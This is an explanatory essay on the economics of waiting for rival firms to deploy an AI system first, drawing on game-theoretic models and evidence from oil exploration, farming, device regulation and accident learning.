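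The example assumes that the firms are identical, know all these numbers and do not compete for customers. It also assumes that the system is either safe for everyone or unsafe for everyone, and that the only way to find out is for one firm to deploy it, which gives the answer immediately. Finally, it assumes that the firms can't pay one another. If they could, a payment of 2 from the second firm to the first would leave each with 6 and remove the reason to wait.

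If a failure comes to light only with probability q, going second is worth 8 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 4 + 4q, and each firm's hazard rate becomes 0.1/q. When q is 0.5, the average wait is 2.5 years instead of five, but each firm's expected value is still 4. Better reporting of failures therefore makes these firms wait longer without leaving them better off. Their customers may still benefit, because only one firm deploys an unsafe system when q is 1, compared with an average of 1.5 firms when q is 0.5.

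The value of waiting also depends on how quickly failures appear. If a failure takes about seven years to show, discounting reduces the value of going second from 8 to 4, and neither firm has any reason to wait. Slow harms, such as the loss of skills that Cai modelled, would therefore give firms little reason to delay deployment, even if everyone expected to learn about them eventually.

The firms also don't have to behave alike. If one of them will never go first, the other's best reply is to deploy immediately. Bulow points out that such one-sided outcomes waste nothing. However, the theory doesn't determine which firm would go first, and each would like the other to believe that it never will.

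### When waiting turns into a race

In general, firms wait for one another when going second is worth more than going first, and race when it is worth less. Economists call the race "preemption", which means moving early to stop a rival from taking the prize.

Suppose the pioneer keeps the best customers, so a follower earns only x from a safe system while the pioneer still earns 10. Going second is worth 0.8x, which is less than the 4 from going first if x is below 5. In this example, a firm that expects to earn less than half of the pioneer's profit as a follower should not wait, even though waiting would let it learn for certain whether the system was safe.

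Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2019), in *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development*, show that a single model can produce both waiting and racing. Two firms can develop a product for a market whose size grows unpredictably, and the second to enter pays a different development cost from the first. Both hold back if imitation is cheap, but if it is expensive they hurry to enter first and enjoy a period of monopoly. At a critical cost of imitation in between, entering first is neither better nor worse than entering second.

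In a race, each firm tries to invest a little before the other, until being first is worth no more than being second. The industry therefore does best at the critical cost, where firms have no reason to stall or rush. In this model, fast growth and high volatility make stalling more likely because they raise the option value of delay, which makes up for the monopoly profits a follower misses.

Firms may also have to watch for a change between waiting each other out and racing to invest first. Steg and Thijssen (2022) study investments that benefit the other firm by an amount that varies over time, and find that firms still need to anticipate preemption. A larger advantage for the follower also does not always mean a longer wait. *Impact of Bayesian learning and externalities on strategic investment*, a 2016 article in *Management Science*, combines learning from the first mover with direct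 effects of one firm's investment on the other. In part of the model where firms are waiting each other out, faster learning brings the first investment forward, the opposite of the result in the two-firm example.

### Free-riding and encouragement

In the cases so far, a single deployment answers the question. Often, though, evidence builds up over many trials, so firms choose how much to experiment as well as when to start. Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, showed that two opposing effects influence how much each player experiments. The free-rider effect is that each player would rather let others do today's experiments. The encouragement effect is that a player may experiment more today so that others will experiment sooner and it can learn from what they find.

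Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, work out a case in which only the free-rider effect survives. Players choose between a safe option that pays s per period and a risky one that pays g on average if it is good and nothing if it is bad. A good option produces occasional successes, at rate λ, and everyone sees them. One success proves that the option is good, while a long run without any makes all the players more pessimistic. If N players cooperated, they would keep trying until the probability of the option being good fell to

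p = μs/((μ + N)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r/λ.

Take s = 1, g = 2 and μ = 1. A lone player gives up when the probability falls to 33%. Ten cooperating players would continue down to 8%, because a success found by one benefits all ten. But when the ten play independently and follow the same strategy, they all stop at 33%, as a lone player would. Encouragement fails here because only a success would draw the others back in, and a player who has had one has nothing left to learn from them. Keller and colleagues show that players can do better by taking turns in ever smaller trials, which can gather close to the efficient amount of information, although too slowly.

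News about AI systems often takes the form of failures, and this changes the result. Keller and Rady (2015), in *Breakdowns*, study a technology that has an unknown failure rate and that users can drop at any time. Their example is lithium-ion aircraft batteries. Airbus went back to nickel-cadmium batteries for its A350 after a series of incidents in which lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires on Boeing's 787. In this model, a firm is always willing to experiment at more pessimistic beliefs when there are other users than when it is alone. A period without failures is mildly good news, so it can bring in other firms, whose experience is useful because the failure rate is still uncertain. Firms still free-ride on each other's experiments, and in the symmetric equilibrium this outweighs the encouragement they get from other users.

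Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, also model people who learn from bad news, but adoption is permanent. For example, consumers considering a new kind of eye surgery can wait for reports of complications. The model also assumes a population so large that no one person's choice affects what the others know. Under these assumptions, no one has a reason to adopt early to encourage others, and only the temptation to wait remains.

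A good product is worth 1 in their model and a bad one costs 1, so adopting at a probability p of good quality is worth 2p − 1. Some consumers adopt while others hold off only if the chance of avoiding a mistake balances the cost of delay:

(1 − p) × (yearly rate at which a bad product would be exposed) = r(2p − 1).

At a discount rate of 10%, the exposure rate must be 0.3 a year when p is 0.8 and must rise to 0.8 a year when p reaches 0.9. The information comes from new adopters, so adoption has to speed up as confidence grows. It then slows when few people are left to adopt. This produces the familiar S-shaped adoption curve without assuming that some people are naturally bolder than others.

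The equation also implies that if users are the only source of news and each adopter's experience becomes twice as likely to reach the public, half as many new consumers adopt, because half as many are needed to produce the required exposure rate. Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. Beyond a certain point, more opportunities to learn from others slow adoption and leave consumers no better off. If consumers differ, these added opportunities can make some worse off without helping anyone. The effect disappears when the news consists of successes, because the prospect of good news gives a consumer who is already willing to adopt no reason to wait, as in Bernanke's bad news principle.

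People may free-ride less than these models predict. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) had pairs of people work on projects of unknown quality in a laboratory. In theory, seeing a partner's effort should discourage work on a joint project, because effort without success suggests the project is bad. Participants updated their beliefs accordingly, yet they put in more effort when their partners could see it, apparently to lead by example. However, a success paid both partners, so they shared more interests than two insurers do. Brütt also cites an earlier experiment that found substantial free-riding.

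### When only the decision is visible

An outsider can often see that a company has deployed an AI system without seeing how well it works. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) consider firms that have private information and learn from one another only by watching who invests.

An example adapted from Ohio State University's lecture notes on the model shows how this can go wrong. A system is equally likely to be good or bad. Deploying it costs 60, and a good one is worth 100 while a bad one is worth nothing. Two firms each run a private pilot, which correctly identifies whether the system is good or bad 70% of the time. A firm whose pilot goes badly never deploys. A firm whose pilot goes well expects to gain 70 − 60 = 10 from deploying now. There is a 58% chance that the other firm's pilot also went well. If the firm knew it had,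 the probability of a good system would be 84% and the expected gain from deploying would be 24.5. If it knew the other pilot had gone badly, it would expect to lose 10 by deploying.

Suppose waiting a round reduces payoffs by 10%, and let m be the probability that a firm with a good pilot deploys at once. A firm that waits and follows only if the other deploys has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.58 × m × 24.5. This equals 10, the expected payoff from deploying at once, when m is about 0.78. In equilibrium, each firm with a good pilot therefore deploys at once 78% of the time and otherwise waits.

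If both pilots go well, there is about a 5% chance that both firms wait. Each then sees the other do nothing, takes this as a sign that the other's pilot went badly, and expects to lose 2 by deploying. Neither ever deploys, even though their two pilots together are good evidence that they should. This is a form of herding, in which people follow what others do (or fail to do) and disregard their own information. Each firm's expected payoff is still 10, the same as if it could not see the other.

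As the number of firms grows, the amount of early investment stops depending on that number, because additional firms delay. Investment then stays very low for a period before it either surges or collapses. If the firms are also very patient, they almost never make an unprofitable investment, but they may still abandon a good one. In the working-paper version, Gale and Chamley (1992) add that this herding depends on fast reactions, and that the risk of herding disappears when more time passes between decisions.

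Hidden results can also lead to too much experimentation. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) models two players who take turns choosing whether to try a risky technology. Each sees the other's choices but not their results. A player who has had a success keeps using the technology, so continued use suggests that it works and keeps the other player hopeful. This gives each player a reason to continue after a failure, since doing so may persuade the other to run another trial.

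Suppose two players can try a technology that has a 60% chance of being good. A good technology succeeds in 80% of trials, and a bad one never succeeds. A trial costs 1, a success pays 2.5, and payoffs in each round count half as much as those in the round before. If everyone can see the results, one failure lowers the probability that the technology is good from 60% to 23%, and both players stop. A planner would stop there too. If results are private, the second player runs another trial because they don't know the first one failed.

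Renault and colleagues prove that players experiment at least as much when results are hidden as when they are public. If players start out optimistic enough that one would experiment alone, then in any equilibrium without randomisation, the number of trials falls at most two short of the ideal and never exceeds twice the ideal. But such equilibria don't always exist, particularly when players are patient. In the model, successes are hidden and players can drop the technology at any time. It would apply less well to a hospital that kept using an AI system because removing it was too expensive, since continued use would reveal little about whether the system worked.

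When moving second also brings a direct advantage, two firms can end up waiting for each other even if their information is private. *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game* (Margaria, 2020) models two firms that each have private information and see only each other's actions. The game still becomes a war of attrition, and once one firm invests, the other either invests at the same instant or never does.

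In a race, hidden bad news makes firms more careful. In *Negative results in science*, Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti (2021) study two rivals competing to be first with a risky project. A firm that is ahead must consider that its rival may have held back because it found a problem. Winning is therefore slightly bad news (the winner's curse), and firms invest later when findings are more likely to be private. In the two-firm war of attrition, a lower q instead brings the first deployment forward.

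### Which firm should go first?

Firms' costs differ, and a firm usually knows more about its own than about anyone else's. *Investment timing and learning externalities* (Décamps and Mariotti, 2004) models two firms that each know their own investment cost but not the other's. Each can learn from its rival's experience and from public news, which may show a project is bad before either firm invests.

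The two-firm example can show what private information does, leaving out the public news. Suppose a failure costs each firm somewhere between 10 and 30, with every value equally likely, and only the firm itself knows the figure. Going first is then worth between 6 and 2, while going second is still worth 8. A firm with more to gain from going first loses more by waiting, so it moves sooner. As time passes without a deployment, each firm learns that the other's value L must be below some level. The time dT it takes for that level to fall by a small amount dL must satisfy

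0.1 × L × dT = (8 − L) × dL/(L − 2).

The left side is the cost of waiting. The right side is the gain if the rival moves, multiplied by the chance that the rival's value lies in the slice dL. Adding up from L = 6 downwards gives the date at which each firm deploys if the other has not:

T = 10 × [3 ln(4/(L − 2)) − 4 ln(6/L)].

| Loss from a failure | Value of going first | Years before the firm deploys |
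|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 25 | 3 | 13.9 |

With private information, the first deployment now comes after four years on average, and the firm with less to lose always makes it. This result assumes that both firms follow the same rule. Décamps and Mariotti's game has only one equilibrium, but Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) show that wars of attrition with private information on both sides generally have infinitely many. In some of them, one side behaves more aggressively or is more likely to give in at the start.

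A planner who knew everyone's costs would choose the firm that gives up least by going first instead of second. If the second firm has to watch for a year before it can follow, a firm that gains B from a safe system and loses K from an unsafe one gives up

(0.8B/1.1) − (0.8B − 0.2K) = 0.2K − 0.073B.

| Firm | Benefit B | Loss K | Cost of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original firm | 10 | 20 | 3.3 |
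| Has less to lose | 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Has more to gain | 40 | 20 | 1.1 |
| Can reverse and recover half the loss | 10 | 10 | 1.3 |

A large benefit matters only because watching another firm takes time. If the second firm could follow immediately, B would cancel out and the planner would consider only the loss. A firm with a K of 20 and a B above 55 would deploy at once whatever the others did, because it would lose more from a year without the system than from the risk of failure.

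The calculation includes only the firm's own losses. When the harm falls on other people, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's disinformation example, the firm with the least to lose may be the wrong one to deploy first.

The organization that risks least by deploying first may also teach the others very little. Suppose ten hospitals are waiting to use a diagnostic system, and each would gain 4q from someone else's trial, where q is the chance that the trial exposes a fault that matters in medicine. An advertising agency could try the underlying model at almost no risk, but if q were only 10%, the ten hospitals would gain 4 in total. If an eleventh hospital ran the trial and q were 90%, the ten would gain 36, far more than the 3.3 that the eleventh would lose by going first.

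## Have people waited for others to try new technologies first?

It is hard to tell why people delay adopting a new technology. A farmer who doesn't plant a new seed may be free-riding by waiting to see the neighbours' harvest, as the theory of waiting games predicts. The farmer may instead be unable to afford the seed, or too cautious to plant it even if there were no neighbours to watch. To tell these reasons apart, a researcher has to know when each person acted, what others nearby had found by then, and how much those findings were worth to someone who waited. Some of the best evidence comes from offshore oil, where governments keep records of every well, and from villages where economists asked farmers whom they talk to.

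### A rush before the deadline

*The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts* (Hendricks and Porter, 1996) studies 2,255 leases that the US government sold off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1979. Each lease covered a tract of about 5,000 acres, and the buyer lost it if they drilled no exploratory well within five years. Before the sale, firms could judge a tract only from seismic surveys. An exploratory well cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars, and only half of the explored tracts ever produced revenue. Neighbouring tracts often share the same geology, so a firm could learn a lot from a well that another firm had paid for.

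Their model has two firms with neighbouring tracts. V is what a firm expects to earn by drilling now, and W is what it expects if it can see the other firm's result first. The discount factor for one quarter, roughly the time it takes to drill a well, is β. If p is the chance that the other firm drills this quarter, a firm is indifferent between drilling and waiting when

V = β[pW + (1 − p)V], so p = (1 − β)V/(β(W − V)).

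This is the balance from the two-firm example in the previous section, in quarterly steps. Hendricks and Porter put V at $3.65 million and β at 0.99. A firm that sees the other's result first saves the cost of a well whenever the other's well is dry, so W − V is about half of $1.5 million, or $0.75 million. That makes p, each firm's chance of drilling in any quarter, about 5%. There is a 15% chance that neither has drilled when the last quarter of the lease begins, in which case both drill because they have nothing left to wait for.

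The model therefore predicts a rush to drill at the end of the lease, and this happened. The table gives the share of still-undrilled tracts on which firms began drilling each year, calculated from Hendricks and Porter's counts. An area here means the tracts the government sold in one place in one year.

| Year of the lease | Areas with up to 10 tracts | Areas with more than 20 tracts |
|---|---|---|
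| 1 | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |

Firms drill their most promising tracts first, leaving the poorer ones, which could explain the decline in the early years without any strategic motive. But it can't explain why drilling picks up again at the end. Lack of money is also unlikely to explain the pattern, since the average winning bid was $6.07 million, about four times the cost of a well. Firms weren't holding out for a better oil price either, because real prices hardly moved during most of the period.

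If the owners of neighbouring tracts had cooperated, they would have acted as a single owner would, drilling one tract promptly and using the result to decide about the rest. Drilling in the smaller areas should then have ended well before the fifth year. It did end early in about 65% of areas with up to ten tracts, but these had only about three tracts on average. A few neighbours may have been able to coordinate, but larger groups apparently could not.

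The information firms used when deciding whether to drill is also consistent with waiting. In the first year, the amount a firm had bid for a tract strongly predicted whether it would drill there. By the fifth year, the bid no longer predicted drilling, and firms relied more on what others had found nearby. Firms never explored 24.3% of the tracts, close to the 25% that the model predicts. In the model, the first of two wells is dry half of the time, and the owner of the other tract then gives up.

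A firm that holds most of an area has less to gain from waiting for others. Such firms did tend to drill sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Firms may also have made poor use of earlier drilling results. Among the tracts they drilled, those in areas with more previous finds did worse than the other variables would predict. Hendricks and Porter suggest that firms misread the evidence or heard about finds late.

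Firms can also have a reason to drill before their neighbours do. Lin points out in *Do Firms Interact Strategically?* that two tracts may sit above the same pool of oil, so whatever one firm pumps is lost to the other. In that case, the incentive to hurry partly offset the incentive to wait for information, which may have been stronger than the delay seen in the Gulf suggests. Firms can remove the reason to hurry by agreeing in advance how to split a shared pool, but such agreements covered only 383 of the 2,255 tracts.

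The firms did not agree on who would drill first, even though the law allowed most of them to bid jointly. Hendricks and Porter think that firms interpreted the same seismic data differently and so could not agree on what each tract was worth. A firm that explained its interpretation to a partner would also have given up an advantage in the next auction.

### What free-riding costs

The Gulf study shows a pattern but doesn't estimate its cost. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) estimates that cost for the northern North Sea between 1964 and 1990. The British government licensed blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres to oil companies. The licences required little drilling, and in nearly a quarter of the blocks that firms explored, they drilled the first well only after the deadline for the required work. The firm that drilled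 a well had sole rights to the results for about five years, after which the government published them.

Hodgson finds that a firm was more likely to explore a block when the firm held more of the surrounding licences. Exploration also fell after licensing rounds that gave other firms more of the nearby blocks. A licence granted to a rival gives the firm another company's exploration to watch, but it doesn't change the firm's finances or make its own block riskier, so neither lack of credit nor plain caution would predict these results.

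Results leaked before the government published them, through shared contractors, data swaps and visible activity at sea. Hodgson estimated that firms saw 64% of their neighbours' results from wells still in the confidential period. Hodgson could not observe the leaks directly, so inferred them from firms' behaviour, assuming that firms react equally to every result they see. For example, the estimate would be 64% if a success in a firm's own well, compared with a failure, raised its chance of drilling again by 10 percentage points, and the same difference in a neighbour's well raised it by 6.4 points.

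Hodgson then used a full model of the firms' decisions to simulate how exploration would have gone under other conditions. The surplus in the table is oil revenue minus the costs of exploration and development, in billions of 2015 dollars. The discounted figures are values in 1964, using a discount rate of about 10% a year.

| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Surplus, discounted | Surplus, undiscounted |
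|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,554 | 34 | 5.4 | 42.4 |
| No free-riding | 1,675 | 56 | 9.3 | 64.5 |
| All results shared, drilling habits unchanged | 1,574 | 39 | 7.0 | 52.3 |
| Results shared, firms maximise joint profit | 2,202 | 89 | 13.0 | 81.6 |

Removing free-riding brings exploration forward by about a year and a half. It also raises undiscounted surplus by 52% and discounted surplus by 73%, because firms find productive blocks sooner and develop more of them. Free-riding therefore cost the industry about 42% of the discounted surplus it could otherwise have had, compared with the third wasted by waiting in the previous section's two-firm example.

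These are estimates of a loss that no government could fully recover. To remove free-riding, Hodgson assumes each firm believes that no other firm will drill again and that no hidden result will become public. Real firms would soon notice that this was false. The development figures also rest on only 50 decisions to develop a block.

Oil prices swung widely in this period, so firms might have been waiting for a better price rather than for their neighbours. Hodgson tested this by simulating firms that expect constant prices, and reports that price uncertainty cost far less than free-riding did. The comparison is doubtful because every figure for this simulation matches the one for another simulation, in which the government groups each firm's licences together. One of the two sets is probably a copying error.

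The effect of making firms share their results immediately is also unclear. They would drill fewer wells on barren ground, but each would have more reason to let others drill first. In one of Hodgson's simulations, full sharing reduces discounted surplus to $4.7 billion once firms adjust. In another, abolishing the confidential period raises it to $6.85 billion, 28% above the baseline. The two simulations describe nearly the same situation, and Hodgson doesn't reconcile their results.

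In the second set of simulations, surplus oddly rises whether the confidential period is abolished or extended to seven and a half years. Abolishing it reduces the number of wells by 2.5% but increases developed blocks per well by 11.6%. Extending it makes waiting for a rival's data less attractive. The actual five-year period gave firms a reason to wait for rivals' results, but still hid results that would have let them drill fewer wells. Anyone designing a rule that publishes failures after a delay should probably consider this, although the best length for North Sea oil may not be best elsewhere.

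### Neighbours as teachers and as a reason to wait

An oil firm mostly wants to know whether there is oil, but a farmer with a new crop has to learn whether it is worth growing and how to grow it, and neighbours can help with both.

Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, followed a nationally representative sample of rural Indian households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds were spreading. Not knowing how to manage the seeds was a significant barrier to planting them, but it shrank as farmers gained experience. Farmers' profits from the seeds rose with their own experience and with their neighbours'.

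The result for profits helps to separate learning from imitation. A farmer who copies the neighbours out of habit or social pressure may plant the new seed sooner, but copying the decision to plant doesn't by itself make the crop more profitable. But neighbours share weather, soil and prices, so such a study has to rule out that the whole village had good years.

Foster and Rosenzweig also found that farmers did not fully count the village's gain from learning when they decided whether to adopt. This is an information externality measured in the field, but it doesn't show that farmers deliberately waited for one another, because a farmer who ignored the neighbours would also try the seeds too little.

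Better evidence of waiting comes from *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (Bandiera and Rasul, 2006), a study of how sunflower spread among farmers. Farmers who knew a few adopters among their family and friends were more likely to plant it than farmers who knew none. Beyond some number, however, knowing more adopters made a farmer less likely to plant it. Farmers who already had better information about the crop were less sensitive to what others did.

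Free-riding explains why farmers become less likely to adopt sunflower when many of their friends already grow it, since next year's information will arrive whether or not they plant any themselves. This resembles Frick and Ishii's saturation effect. Imitation should make adoption rise with every additional adopter, and so should caution, because cautious farmers ought to become bolder as evidence builds up. Lack of credit might keep adoption low everywhere but would not obviously make it fall as more friends adopt. However, adoption could also fall if too many growers nearby pushed down the local price.

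Farmers also don't learn from everyone around them. Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, studied part of Ghana's Eastern Region where pineapple was replacing a traditional mix of maize and cassava. They asked farmers whom they talked to, to identify each farmer's sources of information. When one of these contacts had a surprisingly good result, farmers changed their inputs towards what that contact had used. The effect disappeared for a crop that everyone already knew how to grow, as expected if farmers were learning and not just following their friends.

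Credit could also be mistaken for learning, since a farmer who borrows from a successful friend may buy more fertiliser without having learned anything. *Learning about a new technology* therefore accounts for credit arrangements, along with clan, religion and similar growing conditions. The study measures how farmers learn and doesn't measure delay. It is relevant to waiting because farmers learn little from the results of people they don't talk to, so a farmer who waits for a stranger to try something first may gain nothing.

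*Learning-by-Doing Vs. Learning-From Others* (Tjernstrom 2017) addresses the same difficulty with new maize hybrids. The researchers counted how many people each farmer knew who had tried the hybrids, and also asked what the farmer knew about others' seeds, including whether those others would recommend the hybrids. A farmer who responds to the number of users may be following the crowd, while one who responds to what those users found is more likely to be learning.

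### Letting someone else teach the regulator

A firm can also wait for someone else to get a new kind of product approved. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that, among high-risk medical devices in the United States, the first device of a kind spent 34% longer (7.2 months) in approval than the devices that followed it. Earlier studies of drugs had found an advantage for early movers instead.

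Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, but fell once the regulator published objective guidelines for that type of product. Much of the pioneer's extra wait for approval therefore seems to come from uncertainty over what evidence the regulator will want, and followers benefit when the pioneer has resolved it. Stern put the cost of such a delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

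Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, which fits the idea that the delay hurts most when money is tight. A small company may have to let another go first because, unlike a large one, it can't absorb seven extra months without revenue. Lack of finance and the advantage of going second are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. Stern's figures show that going second had an advantage, but they don't show how many companies held back a finished device for that reason.

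### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

Oil firms could see much of what their neighbours were doing. A drilling rig is visible, and Hendricks and Porter note that a find is hard to hide for long because the firm has to drill more wells to exploit it. Even so, North Sea firms saw only 64% of their rivals' results before publication. Competitors would find it much harder to spot an AI system that wrongly rejects insurance claims. The insurer using it may not notice the errors, and if it does, it has little reason to tell competitors. An adopter of AI should therefore usually expect to learn less from watching others than an oil firm did.

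A firm also has to judge whether someone else's result applies to its own case. In the North Sea, the chances of success on adjacent blocks had a correlation of 0.47, and a firm learned practically nothing from a well three or more blocks away. Two insurers may use the same model with different customers, instructions and staff. Suppose the insurer from the worked example would hear of 64% of failures elsewhere, and 70% of those would also have occurred in its own system. Its effective revelation probability is 0.64 × 0.70, or about 0.45. This is just below the break-even of 0.50, so it should deploy now. If the other insurers' systems were identical to its own, the probability would be 0.64 and it should wait.

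Oil deposits stay where they are, and a farmer can buy the same seed next season, but AI developers replace their models often. This makes old evidence less useful, because a failure that another company found last year may be gone by the time the insurer deploys, and the new version may fail in some other way. However, the product may also improve while the insurer waits, which an oil tract does not. Lessons about how to use a system, such as which decisions staff should check, probably last longer than lessons about a particular version.

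Fracking is a closer parallel in this respect because firms had to learn how best to use a technique. The evidence is mixed. Hodgson cites Steck, who found significant free-riding among these firms, and Covert, who found that firms did not actively experiment when they were unsure which inputs worked best.

The Gulf leases also had an expiry date, so the remaining firms had to decide by then. Most decisions about AI have no such deadline. In Hendricks and Porter's model, the 15% of pairs still waiting in the last quarter would have kept waiting without the deadline.

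Competition gives firms a reason not to wait. An oil firm that drilled second did not lose customers to the firm that drilled first, and the same was largely true of farmers, but an insurer that adopts AI late might lose customers to its rivals. The evidence from oil and farming is therefore a better guide to hospitals in different cities than to insurers selling policies to the same people.

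## Do organisations learn from the failures of others?

An organisation that waits while others deploy an AI system can learn from a failure only if it hears about the failure, somebody works out the cause, and the same cause is present in its own system.

### What accident records show

Aviation has some of the best records for studying whether accidents make organisations safer. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) followed 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. The airlines had 1,346 accidents and incidents, where an incident endangered a flight without causing serious harm. Airlines that had already had more of these events tended to have fewer later on. Industry-wide experience, measured by the miles all airlines had flown, helped only generalists, which flew many types of aircraft. Specialists apparently gained nothing from other airlines' experience, even though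 they had more to learn, averaging 7.4 events per 100,000 departures against 2.8 for generalists.

Even the generalists' gain may have little to do with other airlines' accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan acknowledge that the industry's total mileage grows every year, so its estimated effect also includes the effects of better aircraft and stricter rules.

Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, studied the accident costs of large US freight railroads between 1975 and 2001. When a railroad's accident rate was close to its target, it learned mainly from its own experience. When the rate was far from the target, it learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other railroads. This suggests that companies pay less attention to other companies' records when they are satisfied with their own.

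Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, examined orbital launches worldwide from 1957 to 2004 and found that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes. KC, Staats and Gino (2013), in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations with a new technology. The surgeons learned more from their own successes than from their own failures, but more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes. This may be because people attribute their own failures to bad luck and other people's to mistakes.

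All four studies may overstate how much people learn. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of what had happened before, and ran the usual statistical test on the results. Nobody could have learned anything, yet the test indicated that past failures reduced the chance of another. Across many such simulations, it gave a statistically significant result about half the time, instead of the 5% expected by chance.

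The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose one divides the attempts into runs that each end in a failure. Successes accumulate within a run until the failure, so the test associates more successes with a higher risk of failure. But the next run starts with successes again, and the test can fit these only by attributing them to the preceding failure.

Bennett and Snyder list the airline, railway, rocket and surgeon studies among those that use this method or something close to it, but they did not rerun those studies. When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failure. The arithmetic problem mainly affects the findings about people's own failures. But the findings about other people's failures also rely on running totals, which can make chance patterns look significant.

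### Which failures become visible?

A company can learn from other companies only if it can observe them. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that the observable companies are mostly survivors, because failed companies disappear, and that this makes risky practices look better than they are.

Suppose 100 companies try a risky practice. Thirty gain 50 each, while the other 70 lose 30 each and close, so the average result is a loss of 6. Another 100 companies avoid the practice and gain 5 each. Someone who later studies only the surviving companies will find that those using the practice gained 50 and those avoiding it gained 5, and will probably recommend the practice.

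The same bias can affect AI projects. A company that drops a pilot has little reason to announce it, and a vendor picks its case studies from customers who stayed. An insurer that waits a year may therefore hear mostly good news, even if many projects have failed.

Public databases of AI incidents only partly correct this. The best known, the AI Incident Database, relies mainly on news reports of harm or near-harm involving AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before, but the true number is probably far higher. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which AI invented citations or other material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that his database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026. This is about twice as many cases,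 from one type of failure in one profession, as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2024. The comparison is inexact because the years differ and a general database may group similar events together.

Incident databases are best at capturing failures that are striking, public and obviously due to AI. They are likely to miss a wrongly rejected insurance claim if the customer never learns that AI was involved. They also miss disputes that end in confidential settlements and mistakes that staff correct before any harm is done.

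Another gap is that nobody knows how often people use these systems without trouble. Haunschild and Sullivan could calculate accident rates because US authorities record departures as well as accidents. The 233 AI incidents can't be turned into a rate, so an insurer can learn from them that a failure mode exists but not how likely it is. A rising count may also reflect better reporting rather than greater danger. Recorded airline incidents rose substantially after the US aviation regulator introduced computerised surveillance in 1984.

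Checking every case can reveal a very large number of hidden failures. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. By a conservative estimate, AI invented 146,932 of the citations that appeared in 2025, and journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of such errors. The audit was possible because a computer can check whether a cited paper exists, but there is no such check for most of the mistakes an insurer would worry about.

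### Finding the cause

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954, one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The British airline BOAC grounded its Comets. Investigators had not found the cause, but engineers modified the planes to guard against the causes they thought most likely, such as fire, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

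The first Comet crash was widely known, but nobody knew what to change. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, found the cause by putting a complete fuselage in a tank of water and raising and lowering the pressure inside to imitate flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had made in service, the cabin split at the corner of a window. The metal had developed fatigue cracks, which grow a little each time the cabin is pressurised. Wreckage that the Royal Navy recovered off Elba showed signs of the same kind of failure.

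De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the crashes, and its test section had survived more than 15,000 pressure cycles. But its engineers had earlier put the same section under much higher pressure, which happened to make the metal around the openings last longer. The test therefore gave the company false confidence in an unsafe cabin.

A public inquiry into the Comet's failures heard the evidence in late 1954, and the government published its report early the next year. Competitors could read what had broken and why, and why the tests had missed it. John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled that American manufacturers had admitted the same failure would otherwise have happened to one of them. Boeing's 707 had a thicker skin than the Comet and reinforcements to stop a crack from spreading. But Boeing can't have taken its whole design from the inquiry, because the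 707's prototype first flew in July 1954, before the hearings began.

Accidents with several causes are harder to learn from, especially for outsiders. An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two accidents at the same airline within a year. In one, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced. In the other, mechanics repaired a fault but forgot to put covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil. The airline eventually traced both accidents to its pressure on staff to depart on time. Another airline that had read about only one of them would have learned to be careful about ice, or about engine covers, but would have missed the more important lesson about schedule pressure.

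Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines improved more when their past accidents had varied causes. They think this is because varied causes make it harder to blame the pilot and stop looking for other causes. They estimate that a one standard deviation increase in variety was associated with about 0.9 fewer events per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. Bennett and Snyder's doubts apply to this estimate too.

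Independent investigators can analyse failures for a whole industry. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum) identifies four ways in which railroads learn from failures. A railroad can analyse its own accidents or imitate what others did after theirs. The other two ways depend on outside investigators. A railroad can adopt the recommendations of an agency that investigated a particular accident, or follow rules that regulators made after studying accidents across the industry.

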